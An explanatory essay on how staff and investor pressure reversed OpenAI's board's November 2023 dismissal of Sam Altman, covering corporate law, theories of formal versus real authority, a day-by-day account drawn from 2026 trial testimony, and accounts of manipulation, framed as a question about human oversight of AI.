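# How public and institutional pressure can override a governing board, and what that means for AI oversight

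## What a board may decide and what it can make happen

The governing board of a company, charity, university or hospital holds final legal authority over the organisation, including the power to appoint and dismiss its chief executive. People with no legal say in a board's decisions sometimes undo them anyway. Staff threaten to leave, investors threaten to withhold money, the press and the public take sides, and the board reverses itself or resigns. In the best-known case in artificial intelligence (AI), the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

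After that episode, some writers worried that if outsiders could undo the dismissal of one executive, they could also undo a decision to stop a dangerous AI system. To judge whether that follows, we need to know what a board may lawfully do and what else it needs for its decisions to take effect.

### Powers and duties

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's rules apply. Under the state's *General Corporation Law*, the board directs a corporation's business and affairs unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. No director can use this power alone, but a majority at a properly called meeting can order almost anything the corporation is able to do.

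In exchange, directors owe the organisation two duties, according to lawyers writing in LegalTech News. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves reasonably before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Directors of an ordinary company owe both duties to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the state's guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. Courts defer to the business judgement of directors who meet these duties, which gives directors strong protection in court but does not oblige employees to keep coming to work.

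A board controls a company mainly through its power to dismiss the chief executive, because it has few other powers it can use directly. Directors are mostly part-timers. The bylaws that OpenAI adopted in January 2016, and later sent to California's charity regulator with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), required only one board meeting a year. Between meetings the president, who was also the chief executive, ran the business and directed the other officers, subject to the board's control. A board that wants a product delayed therefore tells the chief executive to delay it, and mostly relies on the chief executive to report whether that happened. The bylaws protected directors who relied on such reports in good faith. If the chief executive stalls or gives the board slanted reports, further instructions won't help, and the board's remaining remedy is to replace the chief executive.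 OpenAI's bylaws made that easy on paper, since the board could remove officers with or without cause.

Shareholders with a majority of a company's voting shares can normally remove any or all of its directors without giving a reason. A charity has no shareholders. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board in 2019, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that nonprofit boards have great power, low engagement and roughly zero accountability, since only the other board members can fire a board member. He added that he had no particular organisation in mind.

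### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and told California that it would do research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI (2019) announced in March of that year that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing, supercomputers, and attracting and keeping talented people, and that no existing legal form would let it raise that much while still serving its mission. Its leaders therefore created a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake. The cap for the first round was 100 times, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

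OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business through a chain of entities, which Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024) pieced together in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* from tax filings and OpenAI's own statements. The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned a small management company. That company had the right to run OpenAI LP as its general partner, and it also managed another operating company in which Microsoft held 49 per cent. The board's control came from this right to manage and did not depend on the nonprofit holding a majority stake. Aprill and colleagues infer from one tax disclosure that the nonprofit's stake was half or less.

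The boards of young technology companies usually consist of founders, representatives of the largest investors and one or two independents. OpenAI's investors had no seats, and its main backers had no power at board level, according to MacLellan (2023) in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, although Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion. They also could not vote the directors out, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, which is what shareholders normally do when they dislike a board's decisions. In November 2023 the board had six members, three who worked at OpenAI (Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three who did not (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner).

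The founders wanted it this way because they expected making money to conflict with their mission, which was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI able to do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. They worried about a competitive race in which nobody had time for safety, and an investor with a board seat has an obvious interest in staying in such a race. OpenAI therefore allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake, and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Every investor and employee signed papers accepting that the mission came first, even at the expense of their own stake. The operating company's agreement also advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

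Lawyers disagree about how far this freed the directors. Writers in LegalTech News doubted that the duty of loyalty lets a board serve the interests of humanity to the exclusion of investors and employees. Aprill and colleagues argue that the directors owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of its charitable purposes, and that a board asking whether its chief executive was advancing those purposes was doing its job. The second reading looks stronger, given what the investors had signed. No court has had to choose between the two readings over the dismissal, because the dispute ended before anyone could bring it to court.

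The bylaws also allowed a majority to act quickly and without warning, though the procedure was more complicated than most accounts suggest. Delaware nonprofits can have "members", who elect and remove directors much as shareholders do. OpenAI's directors were its only members. As members, a majority could remove any director by signing a document, with no meeting or prior notice. Delaware Code (2019) only requires that members who did not sign be told promptly afterwards. As a board, the directors could dismiss an officer, but they could act in writing only if all of them agreed, and otherwise had to call a meeting with at least 48 hours' notice. A majority, four of the six directors, could avoid giving that notice by first using their power as members to remove the dissenting directors, then acting unanimously as the remaining board.

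That is the text of the 2016 bylaws, which capped the board at seven directors. OpenAI listed eight in March 2019, so it probably amended the bylaws in between, and the version in force in 2023 may have differed in other ways. OpenAI has since replaced the whole arrangement. According to its *Our structure*, a foundation has, since October 2025, controlled a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

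### Formal authority and effective control

On paper, then, OpenAI's board was about as powerful as a board can be. It held formal authority, the legal right to make a decision. Effective control is the ability to determine what happens, with or without that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a small model of how someone can have one without the other, using the term "real authority" for effective control. Its first example of such a relationship is the one between a board and its management.

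In the model, the board and the manager can carry out one project or none. The candidate projects look identical at the start, and at least one is so bad that neither would choose at random. The board studies the projects and, with probability *E*, learns what each would bring; otherwise it learns nothing. The manager does the same and succeeds with probability *e*. Learning takes effort for both. The manager then makes a recommendation. If the board knows what the projects would bring, it picks the one it likes best, whatever the manager recommends. If only the manager knows, the board approves the manager's proposal, because the manager's favourite is on average better for the board than doing nothing. If neither knows, no project goes ahead.

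The board's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

where *B* is the value to the board of its favourite project, *g*(*E*) is the cost of learning, and *α*, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the fraction of *B* that the board gets on average when the manager's favourite goes ahead instead. The middle term is the interesting one. With probability (1 − *E*)*e* the manager decides, although the board has every right to.

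Suppose a board learns enough to judge one time in five (*E* = 0.2), a manager does so nine times in ten (*e* = 0.9), and neither's success in learning affects the other's.

| Who knows enough to judge | Probability | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Board and manager | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% | Board |
| Board only | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | Board |
| Manager only | 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% | Manager |
| Neither | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | Nobody; nothing goes ahead |

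The board decides in 20 per cent of cases, or 18 per cent counting only those where it faces a manager who also knows the facts. The manager decides in 72 per cent.

Aghion and Tirole show that who holds formal authority makes a difference only when both the board and the manager are informed. If only the manager knows the facts, he gets his way regardless, and if only the board knows them, even a manager with full legal power would take its advice. Even in the 18 per cent of cases where both are informed, they may want the same thing. If they agree two times in three, the board overrules its manager in 6 cases out of 100. Its legal supremacy changes the outcome only in those six, as long as neither changes how hard they work.

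A manager who expects the board to interfere has less reason to investigate, since his effort is rewarded only when the board is ignorant. If the board raised *E* from 0.2 to 0.5 and the manager's effort, *e*, stayed the same, his share of decisions would fall from 72 to 45 per cent. But his return on effort would also fall, from 0.8 to 0.5 of his favourite project's value to him, so *e* would drop and the organisation would find fewer good projects. Some boards stay ignorant on purpose for this reason. Others are overloaded or rushed. In the model, subordinates have more control when decisions are urgent and when several superiors must agree before anyone can intervene. Part-time directors who oversee a fast-moving AI company fit that description fairly well.

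Aghion and Tirole concede in a footnote that an uninformed board still has some power. If one of the likely projects would harm the board, the directors can withhold approval until the manager produces evidence that his proposal is a different one. The veto is useful even to directors who could not have identified the danger themselves, as long as they can check the evidence.

### Resources, exit and voice

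This explains how a board loses control without noticing, but not how a board could judge for itself, act, and still lose, as OpenAI's did. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed board always gets its way. They don't give the manager the option to quit, because nothing the board can choose leaves him worse off than having no project. They note that the option would be a natural addition if the board's choice could hurt him badly, as a dismissal arguably could.

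Their paper does include part of what is missing. In one variant, the manager goes ahead without approval and the board can stop him afterwards at a cost *c*, so it steps in only when the gain is larger than *c*. Examples of such costs include an impeachment, a golden parachute and the premium in a takeover. The variant could be extended so that other people set *c* after they have seen the decision. For example, directors who value removing a chief executive at 10 and expect 3 in disruption would remove him. If the staff then announced that they would all resign, raising *c* to 15, the directors would take him back even though their opinion of him had not changed.

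*The External Control of Organizations* (1978), by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, gives the standard account of who has power over an organisation and is the founding work of resource dependence theory. An organisation survives by getting things from people it does not command. Those people have power over it to the extent that it cannot do without what they supply, they are free to withhold it, and the organisation cannot get it elsewhere. A hospital's only oxygen supplier therefore has plenty of power over the hospital without a seat on its board, while a supplier of paper clips has none.

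OpenAI's 2019 announcement placed the board outside investors' control, but a few paragraphs earlier it listed what the organisation could not do without: billions of dollars, computing power and talented people. By 2023 Microsoft was both the largest investor and the critical supplier of computing. OpenAI depended on its staff in a different way. It could more or less replace any one researcher, but not nearly all of them at once, so the staff had power only if they could act together. Customers mattered as much as Microsoft or the staff in the long run, but they had much less power over the board because millions of them would have had to coordinate.

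Herbert Simon made a related point about employees decades earlier, in a definition of authority that Aghion and Tirole quote and then set aside. He wrote that a boss has authority only over the actions inside a worker's "area of acceptance". Workers do not carry out orders outside that area, even though the orders are still lawful.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that displeases people: leaving, which he called exit, and staying to complain, which he called voice. Voice is more effective when backed by a threat to take one's labour, money or custom elsewhere. That threat depends on having a good alternative, so it is not credible from an engineer with no other offer. Actual exit can help the board, because when a few critics resign on principle, fewer remain to oppose it. The board is in trouble when nearly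 everyone threatens to leave but is still there.

### What counts as an override

From here on, "override" means the reversal of a board's lawful decision, or the replacement of the board, through harmful consequences imposed by people with no formal right over that decision. The definition applies whether or not the board was right. Several cases are borderline.

Persuasion changes someone's choice by giving them reasons or evidence they can assess, as when a board reverses itself because it has seen new evidence. Pressure changes the choice by changing the consequences of the options. A threat is also information, though. Directors who hear "We will all resign" learn something true and relevant about the future, so a clever advocate could present any override as a board that learned better. The difference is whether the speakers make the fact true themselves. If an accountant shows the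 board that a dismissal will breach a loan agreement, the dismissal would cause the breach whether or not he mentioned it, whereas staff who say they will leave can also decide not to. When evidence and threats arrive together, as they usually do, the test is whether the directors would have changed course on the evidence alone, though often nobody can know this, possibly including the directors.

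Shareholders who vote directors out are using a legal check on the board, not overriding it. The Delaware Code gives them no right to reinstate a chief executive, but it does let them replace the directors who dismissed him. The right to replace the people who make a decision has to count as a right over the decision, or every contested board election would be an override. By the same reasoning, a board that gives in to the threat of such a vote has met an ordinary legal check. The same shareholders would be overriding the board if they threatened to withhold the next round of funding. At OpenAI in 2023, the investors had no vote, so if they helped reverse the board's decision, they could only have done so by threatening or imposing consequences such as withheld funding.

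A court order is a simpler case, because a judge who sets a decision aside has formal authority over it and will normally have found it unlawful, and either fact puts the case outside the definition. Aprill and colleagues list the people who might have taken OpenAI's directors to court: the attorney general of Delaware, perhaps California's, perhaps directors who had lost their seats, and in rare cases a private party authorised by a Delaware court. Threats of litigation are harder to classify, since someone with no real claim who sues to exhaust the board's money and patience is putting pressure on it like anybody else.

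Workers may have every right to strike, but they usually have no right to choose the chief executive. If they win a dismissed chief executive's return by striking, they have overridden the board, lawfully and perhaps admirably, unless a contract or statute gives them a say in that decision.

The hardest case is a board that gives way because holding out would defeat its own purpose. If the board of a charity that exists to make a technology safe dismisses the chief executive, and the whole staff prepares to follow him to a firm with no such board, the directors can hold out and keep their authority, but they will have no staff and the technology will go ahead without them. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management scholar whom MacLellan interviewed during the OpenAI crisis, thought the board might have been right to dismiss Altman and still have endangered the mission by giving up control over the direction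 of AI. It is not clear that the directors agreed. According to the staff's letter to them, quoted in LegalTech News, the board had said that the company's destruction "would be consistent with" its mission.

Directors who yield in such a position may be doing what their duty of loyalty requires. They have still been overridden, because other people created the consequences that made them yield. If the board had reversed itself because the replacement turned out to be bad at the job, it would have been correcting a mistake. Directors on a mission-driven board who have no money at stake are hard to bribe or personally intimidate, which was the point of OpenAI's rules. But the more seriously they take the mission, the more they have to concede when someone credibly threatens it.

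## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were giving up their seats.

Journalists covering those days relied mostly on unnamed sources, some close to the negotiators. A better record came in the spring of 2026, when most of the main participants testified under oath in a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, accused the company, Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose, and Microsoft of helping them. The jury found that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to DW.

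No court has decided whose account of the dismissal is right, and most of the witnesses had something at stake. Altman was a defendant, as was Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, also testified. Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, have since founded their own AI companies. But Sutskever told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he had little financial reason to damage the company.

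### The complaint against Altman

According to Click2Houston (2026), Toner testified that one starting point for the decision was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her. Sutskever said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". The other directors asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a document that ran to 52 pages, according to his deposition. In a New Yorker article of April 2026, covered in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever compiled with others. The two figures may refer to different sets of documents.

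The directors complained that they could not rely on Altman to tell them the truth. In his document, Sutskever accused him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner said the cause was a pattern of problems with Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single thing. In similar testimony, covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and a culture in which others had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, and said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

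Murati, who was not a director, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her most specific allegation was that Altman had said GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced shortly before the dismissal, did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with the board.

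Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). He blamed "misunderstandings" and said he had not been aware of some of the specific accusations. That last point is plausible, since the directors dismissed him without first asking him to respond to the accusations.

The directors were part-time and relied on the chief executive's reports, so this complaint was about as serious as any they could have made. Their remedy under the bylaws was to dismiss him.

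A less flattering account attributes the case against Altman partly to tension between him and Sutskever. In an email to colleagues that weekend, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, *The fate of civilization is at stake*, 2026). Bloomberg reported at the time that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October. According to California Insider, Nadella suggested in court that jealousy or miscommunication might have played a part.

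The directors were relying heavily on a senior executive who may have had his own quarrel with Altman, which was a good reason to check his evidence before acting on it. A grievance would not make the document false, and Murati independently described similar behaviour.

### Friday: one sentence and four resignations

Three directors had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted 4–0 to do so, Piedmont Exedra reported. They told him over a video call at about noon San Francisco time, minutes before the dismissal took effect. Sutskever then called Brockman and told him he was losing his board seat as well. Microsoft's executives learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, Axios reported. Nadella testified that he had not known beforehand and thought a director should have contacted him,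 as the head of OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner", according to Courthouse News.

OpenAI (2023) publicly explained the dismissal in one sentence: after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The directors gave no example. They wrote at more length about the merits of Murati, their choice as interim chief executive, and said they expected "a seamless transition". Brockman would step down as chairman but stay at the company and report to the new chief executive.

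Brockman resigned within hours, writing to staff, "Based on today's news, I quit" (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers also resigned that day, according to SiliconANGLE (2023): Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had worked at OpenAI for seven years. Sutskever defended the decision at an all-staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

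In the days that followed, the directors added very little to their one-sentence explanation, even in private. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond it. Murati, whom the board had just put in charge, pressed the directors for a fuller justification. An internal memo that Axios obtained ruled out "malfeasance" but left the staff to guess why the board had dismissed Altman.

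The directors may have said so little because their evidence came largely from serving executives and was hard to describe without identifying them. But their silence meant that everyone deciding whether to back the board had to do so without seeing its case. Toner gave a fuller account only in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information about ChatGPT's release and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that two executives had reported "psychological abuse" to the directors and supplied screenshots. Altman answered the charge of deceiving the board under oath.

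### Saturday: the campaign for Altman's return

Altman went home to San Francisco and started organising his return. Farrow and Marantz, who give the most detailed account, report that he brought in lawyers, former staff, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Lehane encouraged him to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman insisted several times that every director who had supported his removal should resign.

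According to the same article, Altman told Murati that his team was doing opposition research (looking for damaging material) on her and the people responsible for his removal. Altman has said he does not remember telling her this. But he openly acknowledged Chesky's help in a message to staff on his return, which he and Bret Taylor published. He thanked Chesky and three others, including Taylor and Larry Summers, who had "put their lives on hold" and done "an incredible amount to support the mission". Taylor and Summers were by then on OpenAI's board.

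McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." This account is secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than the rest of her testimony. Such a remark would be consistent with how Altman felt, since he told the court that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal".

The investors had no vote, but they could apply financial and legal pressure. Bloomberg and The Information reported that Microsoft and three investment firms, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global, were trying to get Altman reinstated. A share sale led by Thrive, which valued the company at $86 billion, came into doubt. Some investors talked of suing, and others of writing down their stakes to zero, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to raise money from anyone else. According to Bloomberg, investors had also drawn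 up a list of replacement directors in case the board stepped down. It reportedly included Taylor, a former Salesforce executive.

Microsoft prepared for the possibility that the board would refuse to reinstate Altman. By Saturday, Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for Altman and anyone who came with him, according to documents that California Insider described. Nadella testified that he did not want them to start a company on their own, and did not want recruiters to hire away OpenAI's employees.

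That evening The Verge reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and bring Altman back, but had then missed a deadline for doing so. The claim of an agreement came from someone close to Altman, who had an interest in making the board's departure look settled. The directors may still have discussed such terms, since The Verge also reported that they were talking to Altman about returning. But they did not resign, and by the end of the next day they had hired someone else to run the company.

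### Sunday: Anthropic, Shear and Microsoft's offer

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. Murati, who had replaced Altman as chief executive two days earlier, was trying to rehire him. Bloomberg reported that she and two other top executives were pushing for a new board, and that Altman's return would require the directors to clear him of wrongdoing.

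Her testimony explains how she could do this without having changed her mind about Altman. She told the court that he had deceived her at times and undermined her in her job, but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The interim chief executive the board had chosen therefore agreed with much of its complaint about Altman but disagreed with its decision to remove him.

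The directors were also looking for a way to carry on without him. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned down offers from the board. According to Reuters, Sutskever confirmed in court that the remaining directors met Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude chatbot, to discuss a proposed merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever said he was "not excited" by the idea. Journalists reported at the time that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to negotiate.

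The plan was never carried out, but it is some evidence that the directors were trying to protect the mission and thought it could survive without OpenAI, or at least without OpenAI in its existing form. A board that mainly wanted to keep its own power, or to keep OpenAI independent, would not have discussed handing the company to a competitor.

That night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch. According to Big Technology, Murati had already texted Altman that things looked "directionally very bad" for him and that his replacement would be a "rando Twitch guy". Shear said he would investigate how the dismissal came about, so even the board's own appointee did not consider its explanation sufficient. The Information reported that dozens of employees announced their resignations when they heard of his appointment.

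Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, with Pachocki, Madry and Sidor. Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* on Monday morning that the two men "now work for Microsoft". But Altman soon returned to OpenAI, and he thanked Microsoft for having been ready to take everyone in if "we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

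Microsoft's offer was an unusually good fallback. The company supplied OpenAI's computing and already had a licence to use its technology and sell products based on it, so people who moved there could continue much the same work. Microsoft soon said it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to come, so an engineer who would have had to look for a job after quitting on Friday had one available by Monday.

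Nadella denied in court that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. According to Wang, he said Microsoft had been asking the board for clarity and trying to stabilise OpenAI while making contingency plans. Musk's lawyer argued that Nadella had been instrumental in the outcome. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft could make contingency plans to protect its investment and thereby make it much easier for staff to leave, without demanding Altman's return.

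### Monday: the staff letter and Sutskever's reversal

On Monday 20 November most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The usual figure, 745 of about 770 employees (97 per cent), comes from a count Axios published on Tuesday. Early reports on Monday gave the number only as hundreds, presumably because people were still signing, and Piedmont Exedra's account of the 2026 trial also gives it as "hundreds". A few names either way would make no difference to the board's position. The count does not show why so many people signed, or how much pressure they were under from one another.

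Sutskever was among those who signed the letter demanding the board's resignation, although he still sat on the board. He had helped to organise the dismissal, supplied much of the evidence for it and defended it to the staff three days earlier. He now said publicly that he regretted his "participation in the board's actions".

Fortune (2026) reported that he told the court he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to absorb the staff. Asked why he had reversed himself, he said the instability after the dismissal had put OpenAI's survival in danger, and that "it was a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt.

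Sutskever's testimony under oath shows that he gave in because of the threatened consequences of removing Altman, which he came to see as more serious over the weekend, rather than because of evidence about Altman. He gave no sign in the reported testimony that he had decided he was wrong about him. In 2026 he stood by the document and told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner may have had different reasons for giving in.

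Sutskever also damaged the board's position when he publicly disowned the decision to dismiss Altman. He was one of the four directors who had made it, and the only one of them who worked at the company.

The remaining directors were running out of leverage. The Information reported that more than a hundred of OpenAI's business customers had contacted Anthropic, and others were approaching Google and Microsoft. Some investors were still thinking of writing off their stakes.

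### Tuesday: choosing the new board

By Tuesday the argument was mostly about who would sit on the new board. Altman discussed candidates by text that day with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The messages became public in the Musk case, first with the names blacked out and later with them visible, and GeekWire reviewed the thread.

The Microsoft executives suggested more than a dozen people for the board and objected to some candidates. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

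By the evening Altman was proposing a three-person board of Taylor, D'Angelo and Summers, an economist and former US Treasury secretary. Altman would return as chief executive but would not have a board seat. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial" and called the choice "too risky". Altman was not enthusiastic about the arrangement either, but he told them he would accept it to save the company and asked whether they could accept it too. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

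Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that OpenAI's board could have ignored his suggestions. The board did have the legal right to ignore them. Musk's lawyers argued that the thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role. That is also hard to dispute, since a dismissed chief executive was asking the company's largest investor to approve the people who would supervise him. Still, Microsoft did not get a board of its own choosing. Summers joined over Smith's objection, and D'Angelo stayed although he had voted for the dismissal.

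The two sides announced an agreement late that night, so some accounts date Altman's return to 21 November and others to 22 November. The directors, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate him. Altman accepted an internal investigation of the conduct that had led to his dismissal.

OpenAI completed the change on 29 November. Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft, which previously had no role on the board, would have a non-voting observer. Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer, and Brockman and the three researchers who had resigned on the first day came back. Altman told the staff, "We didn't lose a single employee," and claimed that OpenAI hadn't lost a customer either. If he was right, hardly anyone had to carry out a threat to leave. The directors gave way because they believed the staff would go, and they never found out how many of the 745 would have done so.

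### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December, a committee of Taylor and Summers chose WilmerHale, a large American law firm, to conduct the investigation, and then oversaw the firm's work. Both had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and Altman had proposed them himself. This doesn't show that they interfered, but it is relevant to how much weight to give the result.

*Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reported that OpenAI announced the outcome of the lawyers' review on 8 March 2024. The lawyers had interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman caused the dismissal, and that the statement of 17 November had accurately given the directors' reasons. They also found that the decision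 did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers.

This is harder to reconcile with the testimony than it first appears. Sutskever's document accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", and Murati and Toner both complained about his statements on safety checks. McCauley linked her doubts about oversight to a time when, she said, the stakes for AI safety were about to get "a lot higher".

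The most likely way to reconcile them is that the directors thought Altman would not reliably tell them if a product was dangerous, though they did not think any particular product was. This is an indirect worry about safety, and WilmerHale could reasonably classify it as a loss of trust. In either case, the directors dismissed a person and did not order anyone to switch off or delay an AI system.

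WilmerHale criticised the board for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

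The lawyers concluded that the board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman and that his conduct "did not mandate removal", so both supporters and critics of the dismissal can quote them. OpenAI's new board took the findings as support for keeping him and declared its full confidence in him and Brockman. But a board that can dismiss its chief executive without cause does not need his conduct to mandate removal. Together, the two findings, which appear in the same sentence of the summary, mean that the directors were free either to keep him or to dismiss him. They do not settle whether he had misled the board, which was the accusation against him.

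A full report might have settled that, but OpenAI released only the summary. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it, which suggests that a document existed. Two years later, Farrow and Marantz found that the investigation had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details in oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. OpenAI's summary mentions that WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times and does not mention the delivery of a written report, which fits Altman's recollection somewhat better than OODA Loop's wording. The summary does not show how much the directors outside the committee learned before they endorsed Altman.

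### What the dismissing directors kept and lost

| Date | Board members |
|---|---|
| Before the vote on 17 November 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After the vote | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner |
| After Altman's return | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor |
| From 8 March 2024 | Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Summers, Taylor |

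Altman's return reversed the four directors' decision to remove him. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, and Sutskever resigned from the company in May 2024. But the outcome was partly in the directors' favor. Altman had wanted everyone who voted against him to go, and D'Angelo stayed. Bloomberg reported that Altman's return was supposed to require the old board to clear him. If that was right, he returned without being cleared and had to submit to an investigation. He and Brockman also lost their seats, so for a while Altman answered to a board he did not sit on.

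Altman was off the board for less than four months. On the day OpenAI announced WilmerHale's findings, it reappointed him along with three new directors. One of them was Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, whom Nadella had suggested in the November text messages. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the people who replaced the independent directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience". Brockman did not get his seat back. When GeekWire listed the members of the OpenAI Foundation's board in May 2026, they included Altman and only one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, D'Angelo.

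## Persuasion, pressure and manipulation in the staff revolt

OpenAI's directors took Altman back because they believed that the staff would otherwise leave. Whether the staff's threat is good evidence about the merits of the dismissal depends on why they signed their letter, and on what Altman, Microsoft and the investors had done to win them over. The letter doesn't show whether an engineer signed because she had weighed the board's case and found it poor, because a caller had misled her, or because everyone at the neighbouring desks had already signed.

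### What counts as manipulation

Most philosophers place manipulation between giving people reasons and forcing them, but agree on little else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

Subliminal advertising, if it worked the way people imagine, would bypass reason completely, because people would buy a drink without having thought about it. Hardly any other influence works like that. Someone whose friend makes her feel guilty about her plans still thinks them over, but the guilt affects what she decides. Philosophers could widen the definition of manipulation to cover any influence that isn't rational, but it would then include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

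Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, propose a narrower test: someone manipulates you when they influence your decision in a way they deliberately hide from you. Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of you are tempting you, but you can see what they are doing and decide accordingly. Other friends, who know that you worry about your weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. Susser and colleagues think only the second group has manipulated you, even though the articles are true and you agree that you'd be better off not drinking.

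One objection is that people call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are easy to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that a guilt trip is coercion if the person who recognises it cannot resist it. If she can resist it but doesn't, they argue, she has acted on bad reasons.

Philosophers who treat manipulation as trickery start from cases like that of Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational emotions. Some think the manipulator must himself regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others think it only has to be faulty in fact. An angry caller who believes what he is saying might therefore count as a manipulator on the second view even if he doesn't on the first.

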